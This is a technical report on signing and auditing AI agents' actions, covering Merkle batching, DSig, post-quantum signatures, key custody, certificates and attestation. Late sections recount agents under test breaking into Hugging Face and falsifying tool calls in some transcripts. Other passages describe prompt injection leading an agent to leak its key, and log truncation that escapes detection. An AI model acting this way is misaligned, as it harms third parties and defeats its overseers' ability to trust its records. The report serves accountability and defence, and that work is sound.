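An operator can link many actions with hashes and sign only the result, instead of signing every action. This saves little money with EdDSA, because its signatures are already small and fast. It saves far more with quantum-resistant signatures, which are much larger. However, each action has to wait for its signature.

### A hash chain with signed checkpoints

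The simplest version keeps the log's hash chain and occasionally adds a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's current number of entries and its last link. With one EdDSA checkpoint for every 100 entries, the signatures take up an average of 0.64 bytes per action. Each entry takes another 32 bytes if it also records its link.

Checkpoints are useful even when the operator signs every entry. When Nguyen and Husain tampered with the signed and chained log of their Agent Trust Infrastructure, their checking program detected forged signatures and changes to the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool or the arguments. It did not detect the deletion of entries from the end of the log, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

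In the purchase, the firm could delete the order and everything after it, d3 to d6. The three remaining entries would still have valid signatures and correct links, because the links point only backwards. The auditor would see an agent that asked for a price and never ordered. A checkpoint stored in the same log would not help, since the firm could delete it too. But if the supplier held a checkpoint from 10:12 that gave the log's length as seven, the auditor would know that four entries were missing.

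Bindschaedler and colleagues found a similar gap when they edited or deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event, because no later event holds its hash. When the recorder also kept a Merkle root for every 100 events, it caught the change at all ten. That works only if the intruder can't replace the roots, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deletions at the end of the log after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

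An operator could also keep two versions of a log and show each to a different person. Both chains would be valid, so neither reader could detect the other version from their own copy. In the same tests, the team detected this only after comparing the logs with roots published outside the recorder.

The time between checkpoints determines how many recent entries can disappear unnoticed. A coding agent that acts every 24 seconds takes 40 minutes to reach 100 actions, so signing checkpoints on a timer works better than signing one every 100 actions. One EdDSA checkpoint a second would add only 5.5 MB of signatures a day.

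### One signature for thousands of actions

With a Merkle tree, the firm can prove a single action without handing over the entries around it. The firm collects 4,096 actions, builds a tree over them and signs the root. The proof for one action is 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, and the signature brings the total to 448 bytes.

The firm doesn't need to store these proofs, because a program can rebuild the tree from the log when somebody asks for one. If the firm deletes an entry's content, it must keep its 32-byte hash so that the proofs for other entries still work. The stored signatures take up less than 0.02 bytes per action, so a billion actions need 16 MB instead of 64 GB.

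The saving applies only to the firm's own archive. A supplier that wants to keep proof of one order needs 448 bytes, seven times as much as a separate EdDSA signature. When signatures are larger, batching also greatly reduces the data sent. Sie (2026), in *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*, calculated the reduction for devices such as farm cameras that produce 116-byte records. A device that signs each record with the quantum-safe scheme ML-DSA sends 2,536 bytes per record, which falls to 140 if it signs once per 100 records.

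Sie's devices sign the root together with the number of records and a batch number that must always increase. The count would reveal a shortened batch, and a withheld batch leaves a gap in the batch numbers. Both fields would suit an agent's log.

A single agent acting every 24 seconds would take 27 hours to fill a batch of 4,096 actions. Sie's cameras make a record every ten minutes and sign once a day, so a record can wait up to a day for its signature. If a camera fails before signing, it loses any waiting records it hasn't already sent on.

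### Acting before the signature exists

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 4,000 pump seals at 10:10 and the firm signs that batch of log entries at 10:30. Until then, nothing ties the order to the firm. If the supplier ships at 10:20 and the firm then signs a tree that contains an order for 400, or no order, the supplier can't prove that the firm ordered 4,000. The supplier could wait until 10:30 to ship, since a short delay doesn't matter for pump seals, but a database that held back every reply for 20 minutes would be useless.

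DSig, a system by Aguilera and colleagues, avoids this problem by batching keys instead of actions. The receiver gets the complete proof with the message, and this adds 1,584 bytes per action.

A busy operator can also use very short batches. At 100,000 actions a second, it could sign a tree of 1,000 actions every 10 milliseconds and hold each action back until its proof was ready. Each action would then go out with a proof of ten hashes and an EdDSA signature, which together take 384 bytes. A delay of 10 milliseconds hardly matters after a model call of a second or more. Short batches are attractive when signatures are slow to make, but they would gain little with EdDSA, because two processor cores could sign every action separately.

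### Public logs and outside witnesses

A checkpoint protects the log best when the firm can't take it back, so the firm could publish its checkpoints. Certificate Transparency does this for website certificates. A log operator adds the certificates to a Merkle tree and regularly signs the tree's size and root. Anyone can check that a certificate is in the tree, and that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Crosby and Wallach had described efficient proofs for both checks in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009).

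The purchase log shows how the check on growth works. Right after the order, the log holds d0 to d3 and its root is k. After the last message, it holds seven entries and its root is the hash of k and l. An outsider who kept k at 10:10 needs only one more hash, l. They combine k with l and compare the result with the new root. If the firm had changed the order after 10:10, it could not find a value for l that made the result match the new root.

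A witness is an outside party that does this check every time. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only if the new tree extends the old one. The firm could then show the auditor and the supplier different logs only if it had dishonest witnesses.

The firm can use a public log without publishing what its agents do, by submitting only one 32-byte root for each batch of 4,096 actions. The proof for an order then has 12 hashes up to the batch root and about 20 more up to the log's root, if the log has a million entries. With signatures from the firm, the log operator and two witnesses, the proof comes to 1,280 bytes.

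Publishing the batch root also makes the firm's own records better evidence in its favour. If a public log had the root on the morning of the purchase, the firm must have written 400 that morning, long before the dispute, though it could still have sent the supplier a different number.

The action isn't publicly provable until the log operator adds the root to the log. In Certificate Transparency, the operator can reply at once with a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, but this promise is weaker evidence than an inclusion proof.

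Bindschaedler and colleagues compare public logs with signed digests, timestamping services and blockchains. They argue that only a blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whose records to trust. I think this overstates the difference. The auditor still has to learn from a trusted source which blockchain account belongs to the firm, and that source could also list the keys of the firm's witnesses. The team also compared the alternatives by reasoning, without testing them. They accept that a public log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that already share an auditor.

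### Keys revealed after the message

A message authentication code takes less space than a signature, but anyone who can check one can also forge one. TESLA works around this by having the agent's side tag its orders with a key that only it knows, then publish the key after a fixed delay. Suppose the supplier receives an order and its tag at 10:10, and the key is published at 10:12. The supplier can then check the tag and be confident that the agent's side made it, because nobody else had the key at 10:10. Both sides need clocks that roughly agree.

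A tag might take 16 bytes, plus one key for each time window. The supplier also has to know that the published key is genuine. TESLA takes its keys from a hash chain in reverse order, so the supplier needs only one ordinary signature, made at the start, to check all of them.

The auditor gets much less from this than the supplier does. After 10:12 anyone can compute a valid tag for 4,000 seals, so the supplier would need a witness or a timestamp to prove that it held the tag before then. Aguilera and colleagues therefore describe TESLA's transferability as limited. For an agent log, saving 48 bytes per action compared with EdDSA is not worth this weakness.

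### What quantum-safe signatures cost

DSig is not quantum-safe, because it relies on EdDSA to authenticate its keys. *Evaluating Post-Quantum and Hybrid Signatures for Blockchains* (Mikhaiel and Ghadafi, 2026) cites an estimate that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break Bitcoin's elliptic-curve keys in minutes, under certain assumptions about the hardware. EdDSA keys are about the same size. NIST plans to deprecate such signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

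A log that the firm deletes after six months is probably safe for now. But Kao (2025) points out in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* that hospitals, banks and drug companies routinely keep audit logs for ten years or longer. Someone could copy such a log today and produce altered entries with valid signatures once a quantum computer can break the signature scheme.

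NIST has standardised two replacements that suit a log. ML-DSA relies on mathematical problems about lattices, and SLH-DSA is hash-based. Mikhaiel and Ghadafi timed both on a laptop with an Intel Core i9 processor, using 10,000 simulated transactions per run. The table gives medians over ten runs for the smallest version of each scheme.

| Scheme | Signature (bytes) | Time to sign | Time to check |
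|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (elliptic curve) | 70 | 21 µs | 33 µs |
| Falcon-512 | 655 | 205 µs | 30 µs |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 185 µs | 46 µs |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 279 ms | 300 µs |

Signing times depend heavily on the software and the machine. On a server processor, Sie measured 61 microseconds for ML-DSA-44 and 476 milliseconds for SLH-DSA-128s. A faster variant of SLH-DSA took 23 milliseconds in Sie's test, but its signatures are 17,088 bytes.

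Falcon's signatures are small, but it signs with floating-point arithmetic, which can leak the private key if implemented carelessly. Its standard was also late. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (Lie and Marsh, 2026) reports that, according to public material from May, the final text was expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

Even the 279 milliseconds would barely delay an agent that acts every 24 seconds. One processor core could sign for about 86 such agents with SLH-DSA, or about 130,000 with ML-DSA. Storage is the bigger problem, since a billion signatures take 2.4 TB with ML-DSA and 7.9 TB with SLH-DSA.

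### Single-use keys without EdDSA

DSig could become quantum-safe by signing the root of each batch of 128 keys with ML-DSA instead of EdDSA. The figures below for this design are estimates that combine DSig timings from Aguilera and colleagues with ML-DSA timings from Mikhaiel and Ghadafi. The two sets of timings come from different machines.

| | ML-DSA on every action | Single-use keys, ML-DSA on each batch |
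|---|---|---|
| Self-contained signature (bytes) | 2,420 | 3,940 |
| Stored per action, keeping whole batches (bytes) | 2,420 | 1,315 |
| Wait for signing (µs) | 185 | 0.7 |
| Wait for checking (µs) | 46 | 5.1 |
| Processor time to sign and check (µs) | 231 | 14 |

Replacing EdDSA with ML-DSA increases the self-contained signature from 1,584 bytes to 3,940, because an ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes and an EdDSA signature takes 64. In storage, 128 actions share the ML-DSA signature, so it adds 19 bytes to each. The waiting times stay the same because ML-DSA runs in the background. It takes about 1.4 microseconds per key to sign and 0.4 to check. Sending the longer signature would add about 2.3 microseconds on a 100-gigabit network.

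For agent logs, this reverses the result of the comparison with EdDSA. Single-use keys save most of the computing and nearly half the storage that ML-DSA needs, but their self-contained proofs are larger.

A designer who lengthened DSig's keys and digests as a precaution against quantum attacks would lose its storage saving over ML-DSA. Kniep and colleagues note that quantum computers can also speed up brute-force searches against hash functions, and that longer keys and digests generally offset the speedup. With 24-byte values and a 192-bit digest, DSig would need 101 chains at d = 4. The revealed values alone would take 2,424 bytes, slightly more than an ML-DSA signature.

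The operator could also sign the batch root with SLH-DSA, so that the design relied only on hashes. With 128 keys per batch, each key would need 2.2 milliseconds of background signing, so one core could supply keys for fewer than 500 actions a second. A batch of 4,096 keys would reduce the signing time to 68 microseconds per key.

A Merkle tree over the actions themselves takes far less space than any of the methods above. With 4,096 actions in a batch, an ML-DSA signature adds 0.6 bytes per action and an SLH-DSA signature adds 1.9. Actions again have to wait for their batch to be signed, but Sie suggests a way to avoid this delay in blockchains that would also suit agent logs well. The firm signs each action immediately with an elliptic-curve scheme, then later uses a quantum-safe scheme to sign a tree over the day's signed entries. With EdDSA and ML-DSA, this takes about 65 bytes per action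 at 4,096 actions a day.

In 2036, someone who had worked out the firm's EdDSA key could sign a new order and date it 2026, but they could not add it to a tree whose root the firm had signed in 2026. The firm itself could still sign a backdated tree, so a witness should also hold the root.

For signing daily roots, Sie recommends LMS because Ethereum can check it relatively cheaply today. An LMS key that can make 1,024 signatures lasts 2.8 years at one a day. The signer has to keep count of the single-use keys it has used, and Lie and Marsh say that after a crash it should throw away any key it may already have used. An ordinary server would do better with SLH-DSA, which doesn't require a count, since the server can easily spare half a second a day for signing.

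### Re-signing old logs

Existing logs have only their old signatures. Kao describes two ways to protect them before a quantum computer arrives. The operator can add a quantum-safe signature to every record, or group the records into Merkle trees and sign only the roots.

Kao assumes a stronger version of ML-DSA with 3,309-byte signatures and a speed of 5,000 signatures a second. At that rate, one processor core could re-sign ten million records individually in 34 minutes, and the new signatures would take up 33 GB. For 100 million records in batches of 4,096, the operator would sign one root per batch. The 24,415 signatures would take under five seconds to make and about 81 MB to store. Hashing the records would take longer than signing the roots. These figures are estimates from published benchmarks, not results from a real archive.

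Kao's procedure assumes that nobody has altered the log before the operator re-signs it, and it doesn't check the old signatures. A careful operator would check them first, which would take about an hour on one core for 100 million EdDSA signatures at the speed Aguilera and colleagues measured. Once a quantum computer can forge EdDSA signatures, the check would be useless, because forged signatures would pass it too.

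The new signature shows only that a record existed when the operator re-signed it. If the firm re-signs its log in 2030, an auditor can't conclude that an entry dates from 2026, because the firm could have rewritten the log before re-signing it. An outside copy of a root from 2026 would show that the entry is that old, provided the copy's date didn't depend only on an elliptic-curve signature. For new records, Kao recommends attaching a signature from both the old scheme and the new one, so that a forger has to break both.

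### Side by side

The table assumes batches of 4,096 actions, or 128 for the single-use keys, and a checkpoint every 100 actions. "Stored" is what the firm keeps for each action beyond the entry, if it keeps whole batches and rebuilds proofs on request. "Proof" is what it hands over, besides the entry, to prove one action. The figures in the last three rows are calculated.

| Design | Stored (bytes) | Proof (bytes) | Provable after | Who can check | Quantum-safe |
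|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdDSA on every action | 64 | 64 | 19 µs | Anyone with the signer's public key | No |
| DSig | 1,297 | 1,584 | 0.7 µs | Anyone with the signer's public key | No |
| Hash chain with EdDSA checkpoints | 33 | 64 plus all entries up to the checkpoint | Next checkpoint | Anyone with the signer's public key | No |
| Merkle tree, EdDSA on the root | 0.02 | 448 | End of the batch | Anyone with the signer's public key | No |
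| Public log with two witnesses | 0.02 | 1,280 | Publication of the root | Anyone who also trusts the log's and witnesses' keys | No |
| TESLA | 16 | 16 plus the key | Release of the key | Receivers who had the tag before the key's release | Tags only |
| ML-DSA on every action | 2,420 | 2,420 | 185 µs | Anyone with the signer's public key | Yes |
| SLH-DSA on every action | 7,856 | 7,856 | 279 ms | Anyone with the signer's public key | Yes |
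| Single-use keys, ML-DSA on the key batch | 1,315 | 3,940 | 0.7 µs | Anyone with the signer's public key | Yes |
| Merkle tree, ML-DSA on the root | 0.6 | 2,804 | End of the batch | Anyone with the signer's public key | Yes |
| EdDSA on every action, ML-DSA on a daily tree | 65 | 64, or 2,868 with the tree | 19 µs | Anyone with the signer's public keys | From the end of the day |

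## What happens when the signer cannot know who will verify?

DSig can check a signature in 5.1 microseconds only if the verifier has prepared for it. The design makes four assumptions:

1. The signer knows in advance who will check the signature.
2. The verifier is online and runs DSig's background process, so it can approve keys before any message arrives.
3. The verifier already trusts the signer's EdDSA public key.
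4. The signer and the verifier share a fast network.

Aguilera and colleagues designed DSig for a few tens of servers in one data centre, where an administrator can arrange all of this. The firm's accounts server meets every assumption, but the supplier that the agent found at 09:10 meets none of them at first, and neither does an auditor who arrives six months later. The supplier and the auditor need signatures more than the accounts server does, because they have less reason to trust the firm.

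### What a wrong hint costs

To measure the worst case, Aguilera and colleagues gave the signer wrong hints, so the verifier had not seen the key before the message arrived and had to check the EdDSA signature then. Checking took 39.9 microseconds, compared with 35.6 for plain EdDSA. A wrong hint doesn't slow down signing, so signing, sending and checking together took 41.5 microseconds, 24% less than with plain EdDSA.

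A wrong hint makes DSig slower but doesn't weaken its signatures. Each signature contains the Merkle proof and the EdDSA signature on the batch, so anybody with the signer's public key can check it. If the firm had signed its order with a wrong hint, the supplier could still show the order to the auditor as equally strong proof.

The delay doesn't recur with every message, because the verifier caches the EdDSA result for the rest of the batch. It still has to recompute the Merkle proof for each key, because it doesn't have the batch's tree, but that takes only seven hashes and less than a microsecond. Suppose the accounts server restarts at 10:11 and loses its cache. The signer's queue holds keys from at most five batches, so the server would make at most five slow checks for that signer, adding less than 0.2 milliseconds in total.

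The 24% saving also depends on the test network, which ran at 100 gigabits a second. With a wrong hint, DSig signs 18.2 microseconds faster than EdDSA and verifies 4.3 microseconds slower, a net saving of 13.9. But its signature is 1,520 bytes longer, and on a connection slower than about 875 megabits a second, sending those bytes takes longer than the time saved. With a correct hint, DSig stays faster down to about 250 megabits a second. At 100 megabits a second, the extra bytes take 122 microseconds, so EdDSA would be faster even if the verifier had approved the key in advance.

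### Four verifiers in the purchase

Suppose the purchasing agent also creates a sub-agent at 09:14 to look for cheaper quotes. The table compares the sub-agent with the three other parties that may have to check the purchasing agent's signatures.

| | Accounts server | Sub-agent | Supplier | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the signer know it in advance? | Yes | From 09:14 | From 09:10 | No |
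| Does it run the background process? | Yes | If the harness starts it | Probably not | No |
| Does it already trust the public key? | Yes | If the harness supplies the key | No | No, but it can look the key up |
| Is it on the same fast network? | Yes | Usually | No | No |

The sub-agent is easy to accommodate because the harness that starts it can also hand over the firm's public keys and the current batches of single-use keys, at 4,160 bytes per batch. The sub-agent's side could then check signed instructions quickly from the start. In DSig's published design, the list of verifier groups is part of the signer's setup, so the operator would need software to update the list whenever a sub-agent starts.

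Giving the sub-agent its own DSig signer would be wasteful. The first batch of keys would be ready in about a millisecond, long before the model had chosen an action, but the signer would keep going until it had filled a queue of 512 keys. Filling the queue takes 3.8 milliseconds of processor time and requires sending 16.6 kB to each likely verifier. If the sub-agent takes ten actions and stops, 502 of those keys go unused. Signing the ten actions with EdDSA instead would take 0.19 milliseconds.

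One signer could instead serve all the agents that a harness runs, with each log entry naming the agent that acted. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, recommend identifiers that distinguish even between identical sub-agents. A name in an entry is only as reliable as whoever holds the signing key, but that is also a concern when each sub-agent has its own key on the same machine.

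The supplier is unknown to the firm for only one message. Once the agent has asked for a quote at 09:10, the firm knows who would probably check an order. It could send a batch of keys with the request, and the supplier would have an hour to approve them. But the supplier would have to run DSig, and a correct hint would save only 35 microseconds, less than 0.2% of the 20 milliseconds the order might take to cross the internet.

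At 09:10, the supplier has no reason to believe that the public key belongs to the firm. Of the four assumptions, only trust in the key affects what a signature proves, and every other public-key signature scheme depends on it too.

### Why the auditor hardly notices

No hint included the auditor, but the same caching helps an auditor who reads many entries at once. If the auditor checks m entries from the same batch, the average time per entry in microseconds is roughly

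`35.6 / m + 5.8`

The 5.8 microseconds consist of 5.1 for the single-use signature and at most 0.7 for the Merkle proof. When an auditor verifies a whole batch of 128 entries, the EdDSA check adds 0.28 microseconds per entry, which brings the average to 6.1. Verifying a log of ordinary EdDSA signatures would take 35.6 microseconds per entry, almost six times as long.

The auditor benefits even with much smaller groups of entries. Two entries from the same batch take an average of 23.6 microseconds each to check, and eight take 10.3 each. The benefit disappears only if the auditor checks isolated entries, for example by sampling one in every thousand. Each check then takes the full 39.9 microseconds, 12% longer than with EdDSA.

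The seven entries in the purchase might come from three batches, because the signer keeps a separate queue for each group of verifiers. Checking them all would take about 147 microseconds, compared with 249 for EdDSA. Finding out which public key the firm used that month would take the auditor far longer than either check.

### Sending keys to everyone

Without a hint about who will verify, a DSig signer sends its keys to every known machine. Each machine then receives 32.5 bytes and does 0.28 microseconds of work per key, even if it never sees a message that uses the key. With 30 machines, the total per signature is about 1 kB of traffic and 8 microseconds of processor time, which is quite manageable. With 1,000 machines, it is 32.5 kB and about 280 microseconds.

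If just one machine ends up checking each signature, the verifiers save processor time overall only when there are fewer than about 128 of them. Each machine makes one EdDSA check per batch of 128 keys, so 128 machines together make 128 checks per batch, the same number plain EdDSA would need. With more machines, the operator spends extra processor time to make the final check faster.

The verifier's cache can also cause slow checks, because it holds only the latest 1,024 keys from each signer. Suppose the accounts server belongs both to its own group and to the default group. If the agent's side writes to the accounts constantly, eight new batches of keys for the server's own group could push the default group's keys out of the cache. The server would then have to do a slow check on a message without a hint, even though it had already approved the message's key. A larger cache would prevent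 this and needs only about 100 bytes for each extra key.

On the open internet, a signer could not send its keys to everyone. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents. Sending one key to all of them would take about 49 MB.

### Floods of slow signatures

An attacker could try to overload a server with junk signatures that use invented keys. Each takes 39.9 microseconds to check, so about 25,000 a second would fully occupy one processor core. DSig's canVerifyFast function lets the server handle messages with approved keys first. An attacker could probably copy the details of an approved key onto a junk message to get it handled first, but the server would then need only about 5 microseconds to reject it.

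Unlike the machines in a replication group, the supplier's order server can't ignore messages that are slow to check, because every new customer's first message is slow to check. It could limit slow checks to 1,000 a second, which would take 4% of a core and leave the rest for existing customers. If the attacker sent 25,000 junk messages a second and the server chose which slow messages to check at random, a new customer's order would have about a 4% chance of being checked in any given second.

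The function therefore protects customers the server already knows, but it can't distinguish an honest stranger from an attacker. The supplier would also need ordinary defences, such as limiting how many messages it accepts from each network address. A server that uses plain EdDSA needs those defences too, since 28,000 junk signatures a second would occupy one of its cores.

### One organisation, a federation or an open environment

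Which of DSig's assumptions hold depends largely on how much control the organisations share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and may share infrastructure. In an open environment, agents deal with unknown parties and no central authority governs them.

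DSig can work as its designers intended when one organisation governs every agent, because that organisation can install the public keys, set up the verifier groups and run the background process wherever it is needed. But Reid and colleagues warn that operators may wrongly assume they are in this setting. A system built to deal with human suppliers leaves it as soon as a supplier uses its own agent, because the operator doesn't control that agent. In the purchase, the firm still controls the write to the accounts but not the messages to the supplier.

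A federation can provide a list of members and a shared directory of their keys, so signers would know the likely verifiers and verifiers would know whose keys to trust. But federations usually lack the fast network DSig needs, because members run their machines in different places. A financial exchange whose traders keep their machines in its data centre would be an exception, and DSig would suit it well. For a marketplace spread across the internet, EdDSA would be just as good.

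Reid and colleagues recommend that members of a federation sign segments of their own agents' records and combine the signed segments in a shared log. Each signature commits a member to its version of events. Since one signature covers a whole segment, there is little reason to make signing faster.

An open environment may have no organisation with the authority to issue identities. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent could break a promise and return under a different identity. Its old signature would still verify, but the other party might find no one to hold responsible.

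### Published keys, directories and gateways

The firm could publish its batches of single-use keys on a website, where any verifier could fetch and approve them. This would hardly help the supplier, because fetching a batch takes milliseconds and saves about 35 microseconds. If the supplier received thousands of orders a day from the firm, the firm could send it the batches directly.

If the batches were published, a signature could rely on the published copy and leave out the Merkle proof and the EdDSA signature, saving 288 bytes, or 18%. But the auditor would then depend on somebody keeping the batches for as long as the log is kept. Publication would also reveal roughly how busy the agents were, because a new batch would appear for every 128 signatures. For an agent log, these drawbacks outweigh the savings.

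A directory of long-lived public keys would be far more useful to the supplier. In Web Bot Auth, for example, an agent signs its web requests and its operator publishes the public keys at a web address. A site that has never dealt with the agent can fetch the key and check the request. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations mark their agents' web requests this way even where nobody requires it. The first lookup may take tens of milliseconds, but the supplier can then keep the key.

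Such a directory links a key to a web domain. The supplier still has to find out who owns the domain and whether that company can pay for 4,000 seals. The auditor also needs the key from the month of the order, so a directory that lists only current keys isn't enough. The supplier should save the directory entry with the order, preferably with a dated signature from an outside witness. Otherwise the company could later deny that the key was ever its own.

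Approvals can go out of date, so looking up a key when an order arrives has one advantage over approving it in advance. In an example by Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its procurement agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. DSig's cache has a similar weakness. If the firm withdraws a signer's public key at 10:11, the accounts server may still hold up to 1,024 approved single-use keys from that signer. Aguilera and colleagues leave the application to check a list of withdrawn keys before signing or verifying a message.

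The firm and the supplier could also send their agents' messages through a shared gateway that checks the signatures. The gateway would always be the first verifier, so the signer could give a correct hint. At 190,000 DSig checks a second on two cores, the gateway could serve about 4.6 million agents that each act once every 24 seconds.

If each of those agents had its own signer, the gateway's cache of single-use keys would take about 467 GB, while the agents' EdDSA public keys would take only about 146 MB. But with EdDSA, two cores could serve only about 1.3 million agents, so the gateway would need about four times as many cores. For a large number of slow agents, adding those cores would probably be cheaper than adding the memory.

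The gateway might also delay messages by more than DSig saves, since they would travel through another server. Its main advantage is that it could keep an independent record of the messages. The supplier would not have to trust the gateway's checks completely, because each message would keep the firm's signature, which the supplier could check later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so nobody would have listed it as a likely verifier of the agents' actions.

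Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it used. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline covering about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face had recovered logs from an outside server that the agents used as a base, and it matched them with its own platform's logs.

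OpenAI had a different set of records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the transcripts covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' software environments had restarted.

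The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. It tested its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. To find out which agent had posted a message, METR searched the transcripts for the action that wrote it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, although the only cases METR found were small, obvious experiments.

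OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by matching details. In its technical report, OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Its investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

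Faster signatures would not have helped Hugging Face, because checking them was already fast enough. If each of the 17,600 actions had carried a DSig signature from a different batch, one processor core could have checked them all in 0.7 seconds without any advance preparation. But Hugging Face would have needed a way to find out that the public key belonged to OpenAI, and the signatures would have had to arrive with the actions, which is unlikely in an attack that passes through other people's servers. If OpenAI had signed only its internal log, Hugging Face would first have had to work out that OpenAI was the company to ask.

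## Who holds the signing key, and what does its signature prove?

Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face had signed their actions, and a directory had listed the public key under OpenAI's name. Hugging Face would have learned from the signatures that somebody had used OpenAI's private key, but not whether that was an agent, an engineer or a thief. Anyone with access to the key could have signed, so an auditor has to know where OpenAI kept it.

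In the purchase, the key that signs the order d3 could be in four places. The table assumes that the cloud operator runs both the harness and a gateway, a program that all the agent's outgoing calls pass through.

| Key holder | Whom the signature binds | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | The firm, if a certificate names it as the agent's owner | The agent, anyone who hijacks it and can read the key, and the cloud operator |
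| The harness | The cloud operator | The cloud operator and anyone who breaks into the harness |
| The operator's gateway | The cloud operator | The cloud operator and anyone who breaks into the gateway, but not the agent or the harness |
| The firm | The firm | Anyone who can use the firm's key, in the name of any of its agents |

Keeping the signing key in the agent's own process is the riskiest choice. An agent that can run commands can often read the files its process can read, so instructions on a malicious web page might lead it to send the key to an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that the agent cannot transfer. It also recommends that cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted environment, so that stolen ones don't work elsewhere.

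If the harness or the gateway signs, the supplier has the cloud operator's statement that the firm's agent placed the order. The firm could reply that the operator made a mistake, unless the firm had authorised the operator to sign on its behalf. The supplier would therefore prefer the firm's own signature, but anyone who stole the firm's signing key could sign for all of its agents.

*Notarized Agents* surveys seven other systems that issue signed receipts for agent actions. The agent signs in one, the platform that runs the agent signs in another, and a gateway or proxy, usually under the operator's control, signs in four. The seventh, Signet, also lets the tool's server sign its responses with its own key.

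### Two keys in one system

Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure uses both an agent's key and an organisation's key. Each agent has an Ed25519 key pair, and its identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its public key. An agent can't impersonate another, because it would need the other agent's private key to sign its requests.

The log entries carry a different signature. Each organisation runs a certificate authority, which certifies the organisation's agents and signs the log with the same key. An entry names the agent that made the request and the model that acted, but neither of them signs it.

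This matters if the firm and the supplier both use the system. At 10:10 the purchasing agent would sign its order, and the supplier's software would check the signature and log the resulting action under the supplier's key. That entry would name the firm's agent, but only the supplier would have signed it. A dishonest supplier could falsely log an order for 4,000 seals, and the entry would still pass verification.

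The agent's signature on the request would be much better evidence against the firm. Nguyen and Husain don't log this signature, so the supplier should store it with the entry. They argue that an agent cannot deny a logged action as long as nobody has stolen the organisation's key, but that holds only if the auditor also trusts the organisation. Anyone who stole that key could rewrite the log and issue certificates for agents that don't exist, so an organisation would do better to use separate keys for its log and its certificates.

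### From a key to a responsible firm

A certificate is a signed statement of who owns a public key. In Nguyen and Husain's system, it contains the agent's identifier, organisation and role, as well as the issuer and a validity period. Before the supplier accepts an order, its software checks that the certificate matches the key that signed the request. It also checks that the issuer is a recognised authority belonging to the named organisation, and that the certificate has not expired or been revoked.

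In one simulated attack, an impersonator presented a certificate from an unrecognised authority. With only the key check in place, 56% of attempts failed, because the agent's model sometimes refused the request. With the certificate check, all of them failed. However, the prototype stores the expiry date outside the signed part of the certificate, so somebody who can alter the certificate could extend the date.

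A certificate can show that the agent belongs to the firm, but not who asked it to order pump seals. *AI Identity* (2026) reports a proposal from the Non-Human Identity Management Group that every identity issued to software should have an owner of record. For a particular order, the auditor also needs evidence that someone with authority delegated the task.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that websites use for permissions and logins. As Nguyen and Husain describe the proposal, a user could give an agent limited authority, withdraw it later and leave a clear chain of accountability. Ordinary OAuth doesn't provide such a chain because, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), its tokens cannot link the actions of sub-agents to the agent that created them.

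*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes delegation in more detail. A person or organisation signs a mandate that names the agent, its key, its model and the tools it may use. The mandate can also limit the values the agent passes to a tool. For example, the head of purchasing could allow orders of up to €5,000 until the end of the month. A gateway would let through an order for 400 seals at €12 each (€4,800) and block an order for 4,000 seals. If the agent passes the task to a sub-agent, the new mandate can only be narrower, and the gateway checks every signature in the chain.

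The signed mandate would let the auditor connect the order to a named person at the firm. A supplier that asked to see it would also know that an order for €48,000 exceeded the agent's authority. But the system is still being built and has no measured results. Racioppi also accepts that courts have not settled whether a mandate for software counts as a legal act of delegation.

### What is running behind the key

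An agent's key and certificate keep working even if somebody replaces its model or rewrites its instructions. Attestation is meant to detect such changes by reporting what is running. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, an agent's identity token can list its approved model, its approved tools and a hash of its system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gives it). Each request carries a signed report of the agent's current setup, which the receiver compares with the token.

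In one simulation, an agent's model was swapped for an older one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the job without being stopped when attestation was off. Turning attestation on stopped every attempted swap. It also raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100% when the attacks altered system prompts.

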